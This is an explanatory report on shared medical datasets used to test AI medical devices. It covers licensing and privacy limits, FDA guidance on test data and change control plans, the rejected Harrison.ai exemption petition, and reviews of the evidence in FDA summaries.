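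De-identification can miss identifying details, so the MIMIC team also limited access to credentialed users. The user agreement of PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires applicants to prove that they have completed training in research ethics and privacy law, state the general purpose of their work, and promise to limit the data to "lawful use in scientific research". They must report any identifying information they find, and if they publish results openly, they must also share their code.

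The agreement also forbids passing the data to third parties. PhysioNet announced in 2023 that this includes pasting records into ChatGPT or sending them to an outside company's model over the internet, unless the service guarantees that it won't keep or review them. A company therefore has to arrange where a commercial language model will run before testing it on MIMIC.

### Genomes with known answers

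Genome in a Bottle shares DNA as well as data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology started the consortium in 2012 with sequencing companies, laboratories and the FDA. It grows large batches of cells from a few donors, extracts the DNA and sells it in small vials. A laboratory can sequence this DNA with its own machines and software, then compare the result with a published list of the donor's genetic variants. This tests the whole process, from the chemistry to the final report, whereas an ECG database tests only the algorithm, using recordings made by others.

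Experts cannot determine the correct genotypes by looking at a genome, and each sequencing method produces its own kinds of errors. Zook, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating human sequence data sets provides a resource of benchmark SNP and indel genotype calls*, therefore combined 14 datasets from five sequencing technologies for one woman's genome. They accepted a genotype where the methods agreed or where they could explain why one method was wrong. They marked the remaining regions as uncertain, and standard comparisons against the benchmark exclude those regions.

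Excluding the regions that are hardest to sequence makes the answers reliable but the test easier. In *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022) used newer technology to extend the benchmark for another donor from 85% to 92% of the reference sequence for the non-sex chromosomes. A laboratory's score can drop after such an update even if the laboratory has changed nothing.

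The FDA used this work almost immediately. In November 2013 it authorized Illumina's MiSeqDx, the first high-throughput DNA sequencer it allowed to be marketed for clinical use. The agency said the evidence of accuracy included comparisons with a public reference genome it had developed with NIST. A sequencer can report on millions of positions, and Illumina could not have collected patients with a known variant at each one. With the reference genome, reviewers could instead judge accuracy on a representative part of the genome and extend the conclusion to similar variants elsewhere.

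In 2015 the FDA opened precisionFDA, a website where laboratories can share sequencing data and software and compare their results with the reference genomes. Its Truth Challenge of 2016 gave teams raw data from two people. The answers for the first person were already public, so teams could practice on that data. NIST published the answers for the second only after the deadline. A team from Verily, a sister company of Google, won the award for single-letter variants with a neural network later released as DeepVariant.

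Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022) report in *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* that a second challenge in 2020 covered harder regions of the genome and drew 64 entries from 20 teams. When they rescored the 2016 winning programs against the newer benchmark, error rates rose because the old benchmark had left out many of the regions where those programs failed.

Winning a precisionFDA challenge doesn't authorize anyone to sell a test, but the challenges gave the FDA and industry practice with a common way of counting errors, which a company can use in its own validation. The company still needs other samples, because Genome in a Bottle has only seven donors (the first donor, a woman, and two families of three), and they carry few of the variants that cause disease. A test for cystic fibrosis, for example, has to be validated on DNA that contains cystic fibrosis variants. The MIT-BIH database,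 with only 47 people, has a similar weakness.

### From datasets to leaderboards

Prize competitions had meanwhile become the usual way to test algorithms on a dataset. PhysioNet ran an early one in 2000, when more than a dozen teams tried to detect sleep apnea from ECGs alone, and it has held one every year since. An organizer publishes labeled training cases and withholds the labels of the test cases. Teams submit their answers or, increasingly, their programs, and the organizer scores them all the same way and posts a ranking. Professional societies such as the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) supply data and experts, while websites such as Kaggle and Grand Challenge handle the submissions.

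LUNA16, a Grand Challenge competition built on LIDC-IDRI, added rules that the dataset lacked. The organizers kept 888 scans with thin enough slices and counted a nodule only if at least three of the four radiologists had marked it. This left 1,186 nodules and settled which ones to look for, at least for people who used LUNA16. The organizers could not hide the answers from competitors, because they had been public for years.

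Competitions have also led to better labels. For its 2018 pneumonia contest on Kaggle, the RSNA had radiologists reread 30,000 of NIH's chest X-rays and draw boxes around suspicious areas, as Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations of Possible Pneumonia*. Stanford launched CheXpert with a competition, according to Ridley's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI*.

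*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), by Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, who run such contests themselves, is the best overview. It covers 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, which set 458 tasks. The typical contest had 12 teams, but the median on Kaggle was 1,347. About 39% of the tasks offered prize money, and the median prize was roughly €1,800 where the amount was public, so few people enter for the money. A high rank brings publications and attention, and the winning method often becomes the one that later papers have to beat.

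These tests tend to be small, with a median of 102 cases across all tasks. If one program is right on 90 of 102 cases and another on 92, the leaderboard will rank the second higher, even though the difference could easily be chance. Only 31% of contests accepted entries after the official end, so a company that develops a program two years later often can't get a comparable score.

At least one competition led to a product. Reinke and colleagues cite MammoScreen, software for reading mammograms that grew out of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge and later received FDA clearance. Its maker, Therapixel, still ran a separate reader study with 14 radiologists and 240 mammograms because the contest had measured only standalone performance.

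### What a license means for a device maker

A company can quickly download many of these datasets without gaining the right to use them for its product. Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets* makes its collections free for non-commercial research and requires a commercial license for anything else. BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement*, for a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, forbids sale and lets the owners decide on non-academic uses case by case. Harvard Medical School's *ReXGradient-160K*, another chest X-ray dataset, is open only for "non-commercial research and non-clinical purposes".

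None of these agreements mentions 510(k) submissions in its main terms of use, but a company that tests its program to get permission to sell it would have trouble calling that use non-commercial, even if it sells only the program and not the X-rays. The problem is worse with training data. A company can rerun a test on other cases, but it may have to rebuild a model that it trained on data it had no right to use.

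MIMIC's terms are less clear. "Scientific research" doesn't exclude companies, but it may not cover a test run purely for a regulatory filing. The ban on sharing could also cause trouble if an FDA reviewer asked to see the individual cases. A careful company would get written permission before the test.

The license terms are often inconsistent or unclear. Among the 398 competition tasks whose licensing Reinke and colleagues could assess, one in five had different licenses in different places for the same data, such as one on the website and another in the paper. Another 18% had a clause forbidding "derivatives", and lawyers disagree on whether a trained model is one. These findings are Reinke and colleagues' readings of public documents, not court rulings. But a company has to be able to defend its right to the data for as long as it sells the product, so an ambiguous license is a good reason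 to choose another dataset.

A company needs the owner's permission to use a dataset, which the FDA can't grant, and the data must also be good evidence. LIDC-IDRI, ChestX-ray14 and Genome in a Bottle cause the fewest legal problems, mainly because government agencies paid for them and wanted industry to use them. For CheXpert, a company would have to buy a license, collect its own X-rays instead, or cite a university's published results on the dataset. Citing those results works only if the university tested the same version of the program, and the company may not be able to provide case-by-case results.

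### Privacy and the access rules of 2025

US privacy law lets a hospital share records without each patient's consent after it removes 18 listed identifiers, or after an expert judges the risk of identification to be very small. Names and record numbers are easy to remove from an image file, but the image itself may still identify the patient. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to tell whether two X-rays in ChestX-ray14 came from the same person, which was right about 96% of the time. Someone who had a named person's X-ray from elsewhere could use such a network to look for that person in the public set and learn their other diagnoses.

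Head scans pose a greater privacy risk because they contain a face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) reconstructed faces from the MRI scans of 84 volunteers and matched 70 of them to the right photograph. Finding a match among 84 people is much easier than searching a whole city. Many repositories now blur or remove the face before sharing a scan, which makes it slightly different from the scans a hospital would give a medical AI program.

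A genome identifies the person it came from even after a laboratory removes the name. Genome in a Bottle therefore relies on consent from its two families. They came from the Personal Genome Project, a Harvard study whose volunteers agree to have their genomes published, and they also agreed to commercial use of their cells. Consent of this kind is practical for seven people, but Stanford could hardly have obtained it from 65,240 patients going back to 2002.

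In 2025 the US government added restrictions based on users' location. From April 4, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, which hold most of the genetic data that NIH shares under agreements. Four days later a Justice Department rule took effect that prohibits selling or licensing large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to the same countries. It covers genomic data on more than 100 people and health records on more than 10,000, even with names removed. CheXpert, with 65,240 patients, exceeds the limit, so Stanford could not sell a commercial license to a Chinese device maker, even one preparing an FDA submission.

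The Justice Department's restrictions don't cover data that anyone can download from public repositories, so a developer in Shanghai can still test a program on NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays.

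## What FDA rules and guidance say about shared test data

Even when a license lets a company use a shared dataset, the FDA decides whether the results count as evidence. Its guidance on AI devices does not prohibit testing on cases that someone else collected, and some submissions include public data. How much a company has to prove about a dataset depends on what it uses the dataset for.

| Use of the shared dataset | Who judges whether it is suitable | Example |
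|---|---|---|
| A test named in a standard or in the rules for a device type | A standards committee and the FDA, before any company applies | The ECG databases |
| Part of the test evidence in one submission | FDA reviewers, case by case | The public reference genome used for Illumina's sequencer |
| Development data or a supplementary test | Mostly the company, which still has to describe the data | Public X-rays used to train a model |
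| A qualified development tool | The FDA, for one stated purpose | Pathologists' readings of breast cancer slides (proposed) |

A maker of arrhythmia detectors can cite the ECG standard instead of defending the choice of 47 patients from Boston as test data. Where no such standard exists, the company has to justify its choice of test dataset. It has more freedom with development data, because a good test on separate cases should expose any problems caused by poor training data. But the FDA still wants a description of the training data, and if the company started from a pre-trained model, it should name the dataset used to train that model.

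### Datasets as qualified tools

The FDA's voluntary Medical Device Development Tools program offers a way to get a dataset accepted in advance. The FDA evaluates a tool for assessing devices, such as a questionnaire, a biomarker test or a computer model, and qualifies it for a stated "context of use". Any company can then use the tool for that purpose without proving again that it is sound. If a dataset were qualified, companies would no longer have to justify its labels and choice of patients in every submission, though their devices would still have to perform well on it.

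An FDA-led team has worked toward this in pathology. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the pilot study. The team digitized 64 slides of breast cancer biopsies, all from one clinical site, and asked pathologists to estimate the density of immune cells in the tissue around the tumor. Nineteen pathologists made 1,645 evaluations of small regions, and they often disagreed. Many of the slides had few immune cells, so the pilot set would have been a poor test of how a program handles high densities. The team planned larger studies and intended to ask for feedback through the tools program. The dataset was still a candidate at that point, and the team had yet to work out how many patients it needed, from which populations, and how to train the pathologists.

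### What the 2025 draft guidance asks for

The FDA's most detailed advice on test data is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. Even if finalized, the guidance would only make recommendations, and a company could take another approach that satisfies the law. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two trade associations complained that the draft partly repeated existing guidance.

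The FDA still had not finalized the draft guidance in October 2026. The final version was on the second-priority "B-list" in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but the agency did not publish it that fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reported on October 2, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Companies have reason to follow the draft anyway, because the FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI devices. The agency is dealing with generative AI separately, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

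Under the draft, a company that uses a pre-existing database should explain why the database is appropriate, name the hospitals, give the collection dates and describe the limitations. It should also track dataset versions, which matters for public collections because their labels can change, as the MIT-BIH labels have.

The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the company should describe how it kept the test data away from developers. The FDA is worried about models that learn the quirks of one hospital or scanner. Suppose the photos of melanomas in a dataset include a ruler and the photos of harmless moles do not. A model may learn to detect rulers, and it will still score well on other photos from the same dataset. Testing on data from the same source is an easy mistake to make with shared datasets, since many come already split into training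 and test data from the same hospital.

In the draft, the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", though it sets no minimum. It says a single site is generally not enough to judge whether the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital.

A company that tests on foreign patients should compare those patients, and their country's medical practice, with those in the US. The FDA warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than traditional devices because they can be more sensitive to peculiarities of the data. PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, could therefore supplement US test data but would be a weak choice as the only test set.

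A company may clean its training data, for example by removing duplicates and incomplete records, but it should process the test data only in ways that match real use. Datasets that someone else has already filtered can therefore be a problem. LUNA16, for instance, includes only CT scans with thin slices. A company testing on it would have to justify leaving out scans with thicker slices, unless its product also rejects them.

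For the reference standard, the FDA wants the "best available representative truth" about each case, along with a description of its uncertainty. If clinicians provided the answers, the company should report:

- how many took part, and their qualifications
- what information they had, and what grading protocol they followed
- whether they worked without seeing each other's answers
- how the company combined their answers, and how much they disagreed

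LIDC-IDRI documented most of this for its four radiologists. A company using labels that software extracted from reports would have very little to list.

The company should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. A subgroup doesn't have to be large enough for statistically significant results unless the company makes a specific claim about it. If a public dataset lacks some of this information, such as demographic data, the company may still be able to use it if it explains why the test is adequate without that information.

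The company should set its success criteria and justify the number of cases before the test. It should also identify which version of the model it tested, so that the FDA can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the results. Showing that no one did is harder with a public dataset, because the engineers may have run the model on it many times before the official test.

The draft includes a sample model card (a short, structured description of a model, its performance and its limitations) and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one. If companies filled in this format properly, outsiders could find out much more easily what data a product was tested on. But the format is optional, and a vague model card would be no better than a vague summary.

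A company unsure about a dataset can ask the FDA before submitting, through a Q-Submission. This is probably worth the delay for any company planning to rely heavily on public data, since it might have to collect and label new data if the FDA rejects its test set.

### Testing updates on the same cases

AI developers update their models often, and each update needs another test. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get the FDA's agreement to certain updates in advance, so it can make them without a new submission for each one. The FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, describes a plan that covers the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

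The FDA first finalized its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) quotes that edition's definition of test data as cases "never shown to the algorithm during training". Test data should typically represent the intended patients and settings. They should also be independent of the training and tuning data, and generally come from multiple sites that supplied neither. So a company that uses a public dataset to choose among versions of its model can't also present it as independent test data, even if it left that dataset out of training.

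This rule is easy to break early in a project. Lenz and Baumhardt (2025), in *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, were struck by how much control the FDA expects over data used in early research, before a company has decided to develop a product. Engineers often try out ideas on public data because the data are free and immediately available. If an idea becomes a product, the company will need different cases to test it.

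A change control plan also creates a temptation to reuse test data. Suppose a company tests 20 candidate updates on the same 500 X-rays and releases the one with the highest score. Part of that update's advantage may be luck on those particular X-rays. The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, first issued in 2012 for radiology software that marks suspicious areas, deals with this problem directly. The agency accepts that test cases are hard to collect and allows companies to reuse them, but recommends several controls:

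- Select the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
- Retire images from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how many times any case can be used.
- Keep the cases away from developers, who should see only summary results.
- Log each use of the data, including who had access and what the results were.

A company could apply some of these controls to its own copy of a public dataset, but not to anyone else's. An engineer may have worked with the same images at university, or the company may start from a public model trained on them. Most public datasets also don't grow, and the equipment used to collect their data gets older every year. Lenz and Baumhardt explain that a data collection protocol in a change control plan should cover when to add new data or remove old data, so that the cases keep up with changes in technology, patients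 and clinical practice. A third party with a sequestered, regularly updated dataset could follow these recommendations much more easily.

### A public X-ray dataset as the only test

Suppose the pneumothorax company trains its program on X-rays from its three partner hospitals, then wants to submit results on NIH's ChestX-ray14 as its only test evidence. The program is meant to help radiologists read X-rays. The verdicts below on that plan are based on the draft guidance and are not FDA decisions.

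| What the FDA asks for | What ChestX-ray14 offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Named sites and dates | The NIH Clinical Center, 1992 to 2015 | Meets |
| Different sites from development | The company trained on X-rays from other hospitals | Meets |
| Enough cases | About 5,300 images labeled positive for pneumothorax | Meets |
| Match to the intended US patients | US patients, but enrolled in research studies, and many with advanced lung disease | Partly meets |
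| Results by subgroup | Age, sex and the direction of the X-ray, but not race, ethnicity or machine model | Partly meets |
| Several clinical sites | One hospital | Fails |
| Test data hidden from developers | Images and labels online since 2017 | Fails |
| A well-supported reference standard | Labels that software took from radiology reports | Fails |
| Range of disease severity | No labels for the size of a pneumothorax | Fails |
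| Processing that matches real use | Reduced-size image files instead of the hospital's originals | Fails, unless the product reduces images in the same way |
| Performance with radiologists | No readings with and without the program | Fails without a reader study |

The large number of cases doesn't make up for the failures. If the program flagged 90% of 5,300 positive images, and each came from a different patient, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend less than one percentage point either way. (Many patients have several images, so the real uncertainty is larger.) But this would be a precise estimate of how often the program's output matches that of NIH's labeling software for patients at one research hospital, whereas the FDA wants to know how often the program finds a pneumothorax in the patients the product will be used on.

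The company could fix some of the problems fairly cheaply. Three radiologists could reread 2,000 of the images and record the size of each pneumothorax in about 100 hours combined, at one minute per image. If the company kept the new labels from its engineers, it would also restore some of the secrecy lost when the old labels were made public. This wouldn't help if the model had already trained on the same images with the old labels, so the company would have to check what data any pre-trained model it used had been trained on.

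The company could also add images from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It would then nominally have three geographically diverse US sites, in Maryland, California and Massachusetts. But all three are research or teaching hospitals, so it would still have no X-rays from a community hospital. It would also have to resolve any licensing issues.

By this point, the company might as well collect new X-rays from hospitals it hasn't worked with. ChestX-ray14 would still be useful as a supplementary test. If the program did much worse on it than on the new X-rays, the company could investigate whether sicker patients, older equipment or wrong labels were the cause.

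The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database would not meet several criteria in the same table, such as those on the number of sites and hidden test data. The FDA still accepts it for arrhythmia detectors because a recognized standard and the special controls for those devices point to it. The agency intends the 2025 draft to supplement device-specific recommendations like these, not replace them. A company can't infer from the ECG precedent that the FDA will accept a public dataset in radiology, where reviewers have to judge the data without such a standard.

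### The proposal to skip FDA review

Reviewers can raise these objections only if they see the test before the product goes on sale. Harrison.ai's petition, which the FDA rejected in April 2026, would have exempted some companies' new radiology programs from that review.

According to FDA's notice of the petition (2025), a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier 510(k) clearance to qualify. For triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent cases, that clearance had to be for the same device type. For software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them or does both, a clearance for any of those three types was enough. A company with a cleared program for mammograms might therefore have been able to launch one for lung scans without another 510(k). It would also have needed a plan for monitoring the product after launch and measures for transparency and user training.

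The existing special controls would have remained in force, so companies would still have had to test their products. But the FDA wouldn't have reviewed the choice of test cases, the reference standard or the results beforehand. The conditions in the notice also didn't include a common test set on which a third party could run each new program. Such a test could have replaced part of the FDA's review, although someone would have had to build a suitable dataset for each task.

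Harrison.ai argued that the US was missing out on useful AI. The company's article *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It puts AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at around 1%, far below use in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and blames regulation for the gap. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the petition's claim that manufacturers often offer limited versions of their products in the US, cleared only for narrow tasks.

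The complaint about narrow products is plausible, since each new task can require its own test data and review. The low rate of use is weaker evidence. Carey reported that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone, so hospitals had plenty to choose from. Cost, or doubts about whether the products help, could also explain the low use. Harrison.ai also stood to gain from the exemption.

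The FDA received more than 45 comments, and most opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America acknowledged the problems that Harrison.ai described but called the exemption an "inadequate and potentially harmful" response. The American College of Radiology instead set out conditions in case the FDA went ahead, including narrower eligibility and more direct FDA oversight of exempt products, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

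The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, raised the most relevant objection for test data in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It argued that a program's performance can change with the scanner, the patients and the way a hospital works, even if nobody changes the software. It wanted any exempt product to have been tested at several sites across diverse health systems, with public results for subgroups. It also pointed to older mammogram detection software, which hospitals adopted widely before there was good evidence that it helped patients. A large study later found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or the cancer detection rate. The FDA had reviewed that software, so the example also shows that premarket review doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients.

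Harrison.ai's representative submitted the petition on October 22, 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA hadn't responded within 180 days. The FDA rejected it on April 1, less than three weeks before the deadline. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the FDA argued the exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it.

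The agency also refused to treat different types of software as interchangeable. A program that searches an image for suspicious spots needs a different test from one that scores a spot the radiologist has already marked. Carey also reported that the FDA objected to letting manufacturers decide what monitoring their products needed when the agency had no way to evaluate each plan.

The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans to achieve some of the petition's aims and that they consult the agency early. A company with such a plan can update a cleared product without repeated submissions, but the FDA still reviews the original test and the methods for testing later versions.

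## What reviews of authorized devices found about their test data

The FDA keeps most of each submission confidential, so outsiders have to rely on public summaries and trial registries to learn how companies tested their AI devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which enrolls new patients instead of using stored cases. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was a direct benefit to patients, such as longer survival, fewer strokes or better daily functioning.

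In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine had more than 500. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

The paper's title claims more than its method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues collected trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages and ran an automated search of the medical literature for device names, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance or that the company left out of its summary. Their own table also lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. It is safer to say that they found three devices with such a trial than that only three exist.

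Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. A study of death rates would be a poor use of money for a program that only outlines organs on a scan, but the case for an outcomes trial is much stronger if the program decides which patients a radiologist sees first. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of non-AI devices, so they can't tell whether AI devices have weaker evidence than others.

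Trials were especially rare in radiology, with three for 1,059 devices, while cardiovascular devices had 12 for 126. For most radiology devices, the main evidence of accuracy is probably a test on stored images. A shared dataset could supply those images, but it couldn't show whether the device would have changed anyone's treatment.

### Why the counts differ

Other reviews found more prospective testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) used the FDA's public documents on 903 devices. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) covered 1,016 devices. The table also includes a review of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

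| Devices reviewed | What counted as prospective testing | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,357 | A registered trial linked to the device | 34 (2.5%) |
| 903 | A prospective or randomized study in the FDA's documents | 53 (5.9%) |
| 691 | A summary reporting prospective data, alone or with older data | 53 (7.7%) |
| 1,016 | Any reference to prospective validation | Fewer than 20% |

A company can run a prospective study without registering it, or register it without giving the registration number in its summary, which would explain much of the gap between 2.5% and the higher figures. Even the 53 devices that Windecker and colleagues found are a minimum, because they found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, but the documents for 259 of those didn't give the study's design.

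The totals differ partly because the FDA's list keeps growing. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that counted 1,430 devices through the end of 2025, 73 more than Abulibdeh and colleagues counted as of early December. The two counts may also differ because Abulibdeh and colleagues removed duplicates and used an American College of Radiology catalog as well as the FDA's list.

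Researchers can also misjudge what period the list covers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) analyzes 168 devices as the full set for 2024, using a list downloaded on May 17, 2025. But the FDA's July 2025 update added 211 devices authorized since September 28, 2024, according to Carey in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The 168 devices therefore probably cover only about the first nine months of 2024. This would also explain why Loganathan and colleagues give the same total of 1,016 for December 2024 and May 2025.

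The choice of denominator can matter even more. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. One principle, universality, covers testing at several institutions or on external datasets. They report such evidence in 174 of 519 summaries (34%), after excluding 586 of the original 1,105 for containing no relevant evidence. If none of the excluded summaries had evidence of universality, the share among all 1,105 was 16%.

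Salih and colleagues report that 128 of the 519 summaries, about a quarter, had no evidence for any of the six principles. They had excluded other summaries for lack of evidence, and including those would raise the share to about 65%. It isn't clear why they kept the 128 but excluded the others, so their percentages shouldn't be read as rates for all AI devices.

### Sample sizes, hospitals and reference standards

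Among the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 323 had a summary that gave a sample size. The median was 300, and half were between 135 and 700. The review calls these training samples in its abstract but just samples in its table. A median of 300 is more plausible for test data, since modern image programs usually train on far more cases. But the largest sample was 374,160, so the figures may mix training and test data.

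An older review covered 151 imaging devices cleared by November 2021. Summaries for 81 of them gave the number of test cases. The average was 799, raised by a few very large tests. The median was 588 cases for X-ray programs, 284 for CT and 180 for MRI.

A test on 300 cases is about three times as large as the median test in an imaging competition, but it's small for checking whether a program works equally well for different groups. Suppose 150 of the 300 patients have the disease and the program detects it in 135 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. If 18 of the diseased patients are Black and the program detects the disease in 16 of them, the interval for Black patients is about 67% to 97%, so the program could be missing a third of diseased Black patients without this test reliably showing it.

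Far fewer summaries, only 127 of the 691, gave the number of hospitals or other sites. The median among those was four, which would satisfy the FDA's 2025 suggestion of at least three sites if enough of them were in the United States. But companies that tested at one hospital have an obvious reason not to mention it. In the review of 151 devices, 51 summaries described data from several centers, three described data from one, and 97 didn't specify.

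Readers often can't tell what the company treated as the correct answer either. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, examined 98 radiology programs cleared by October 2023 that detect disease, help diagnose it or alert doctors to urgent cases. They searched the summaries, product websites and any publications listed there:

| Reference standard | Programs |
|---|---|
| Not described | 56 |
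| Expert judgment, with no details of the experts' qualifications | 27 |
| Biopsy | 7 |
| Experts applying an established clinical standard | 5 |
| Measurement by another medical device | 3 |

These sources did not include the image-labeling instructions for any of the 98 programs. In the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, for example, the rule for what counts as a nodule can greatly change a program's measured sensitivity. A reader who sees a sensitivity of 90% but no reference standard can't tell how hard the test was.

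Comparing a device with its predicate may not help. For example, Youssef and colleagues found that the maker of one pneumothorax program had claimed it was equivalent to a program that finds bone fractures.

### Who the patients were

The review of 691 devices reports that only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the people studied. This figure seems to cover only race and ethnicity, because the review sorts all 31 by their share of minority patients and because more summaries than that (37) reported performance by age. A separate review of 692 devices, which Salih and colleagues cite, found that race or ethnicity was reported for 3.6% of the validation datasets and age for about 18%.

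The abstract of the analysis of 168 devices from 2024 says that 15.5% of summaries provided demographic data, but this figure also counts only race or ethnicity. Sex appeared in 43.5% of summaries, and either sex or race in 45.8%.

After allowing for these definitions, reporting of race and ethnicity seems to have improved, from about 4% for devices cleared by mid-2023 to 15.5% in 2024. Different teams read the summaries, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Salih and colleagues also found that evidence on fairness, such as results for different groups, appeared in 13% of the summaries they analyzed from 2021 and 34% of those from 2025.

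A company can describe its test patients without reporting how well the device worked for each group. For example, it can report that 52% of the patients were women but not give the sensitivity for women. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, and on age subgroups for 117. These are 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

The registered trials often excluded some groups of people. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that five of the 12 cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, and nearly all the trials excluded children. This can be reasonable, especially if the device isn't meant for those patients. Only nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported one by race or ethnicity.

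### How often summaries name a public dataset

None of these reviews counted how many summaries name a public dataset, so the share is unknown. The closest figure is from the review of 691 devices, which found testing or validation data online for 79 of them (11.4%). That figure was 28% for devices cleared from 2021 on and under 2% for older ones. But the review doesn't separate existing public datasets from data that a company published itself, so 11.4% doesn't measure how often companies tested on benchmarks. Youssef and colleagues looked at training data instead and found it accessible for only one of the 98 programs they reviewed.

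One example is V5med Lung AI, a program that marks possible nodules on chest CT scans, which the FDA cleared in March 2025. According to Innolitics, V5med measured how the program affected radiologists' detection of nodules by having them read 340 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study of screening in current and former heavy smokers. Scans from a screening trial suit the program because it is meant for people without symptoms. The trial also drew patients from many US hospitals, which would be expensive for a company to arrange itself.

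The scans date from the 2000s, so testing on them can't show how the program performs on the newest scanners. Other developers have used the same collection for years, so a company relying on it would also have to rule out overlap with its training data. But using public images didn't excuse V5med from a reader study, and the combination of the two makes this a useful precedent.

The SafeBeat Rx summary and the FDA's account of Illumina's DNA sequencer, both discussed earlier, also cite shared data. ECG analysis and DNA sequencing have agreed ways to score a device against such data, but radiology mostly doesn't, so a radiology company gains less from using a public dataset.

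A public dataset may also appear in a company's research papers but not in its FDA summary. For example, Youssef and colleagues found a published reader study of a breast cancer program that referred to a public mammography database from the University of South Florida for its definitions.

For some devices, nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether the company used public data. Open Minds' *Half Of 24 FDA-Approved Clinical AI Or Machine Learning Devices For Use* reports that 12 of 24 devices for people with dementia had no public information on their training or validation data. Some of the 12 companies may have used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, an obvious source for such devices, which shares brain scans with approved researchers.

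Companies probably name public datasets only rarely, at least as their main test evidence. Many of the datasets' licenses forbid commercial use, and the FDA wants test data that developers haven't seen. Public data are easier to use in early development, but the summaries tend to include even less about training data than about test data.

### What a gap in a summary can mean

A company may have done a test that its summary doesn't mention. The FDA may have received hundreds of pages of results, of which the public sees a paragraph. The review of 151 imaging devices, for example, found clinical data mentioned in only 97 summaries, yet it states that all 151 companies used clinical data. It doesn't explain the basis for this claim about the other 54, though the claim may well be correct.

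News reports can present a lack of published evidence as a fact about the device itself. Medical Xpress (2024) covered a review of 521 devices under a headline about devices "not trained on real patient data". The researchers had looked for reports of clinical validation, and a company can train its program on real X-rays without publishing any test results.

Windecker and colleagues found an explicit statement that the company had done no clinical performance study for 218 of the 903 devices they reviewed (24%). For another 180, they found no mention of whether the company had done one. Some of those 180 may have had a study, so adding them to the 218 could overstate the number of devices without one.

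Even with an explicit "no clinical study", a company may have tested the program on patient data. Companies sometimes describe a test on stored images as non-clinical because they enrolled no patients for it. For software that only sharpens an image, much of the evidence may also come from measurements on a phantom, an object of known shape used to check scanners. A review that records only yes or no for each device can't capture these differences.

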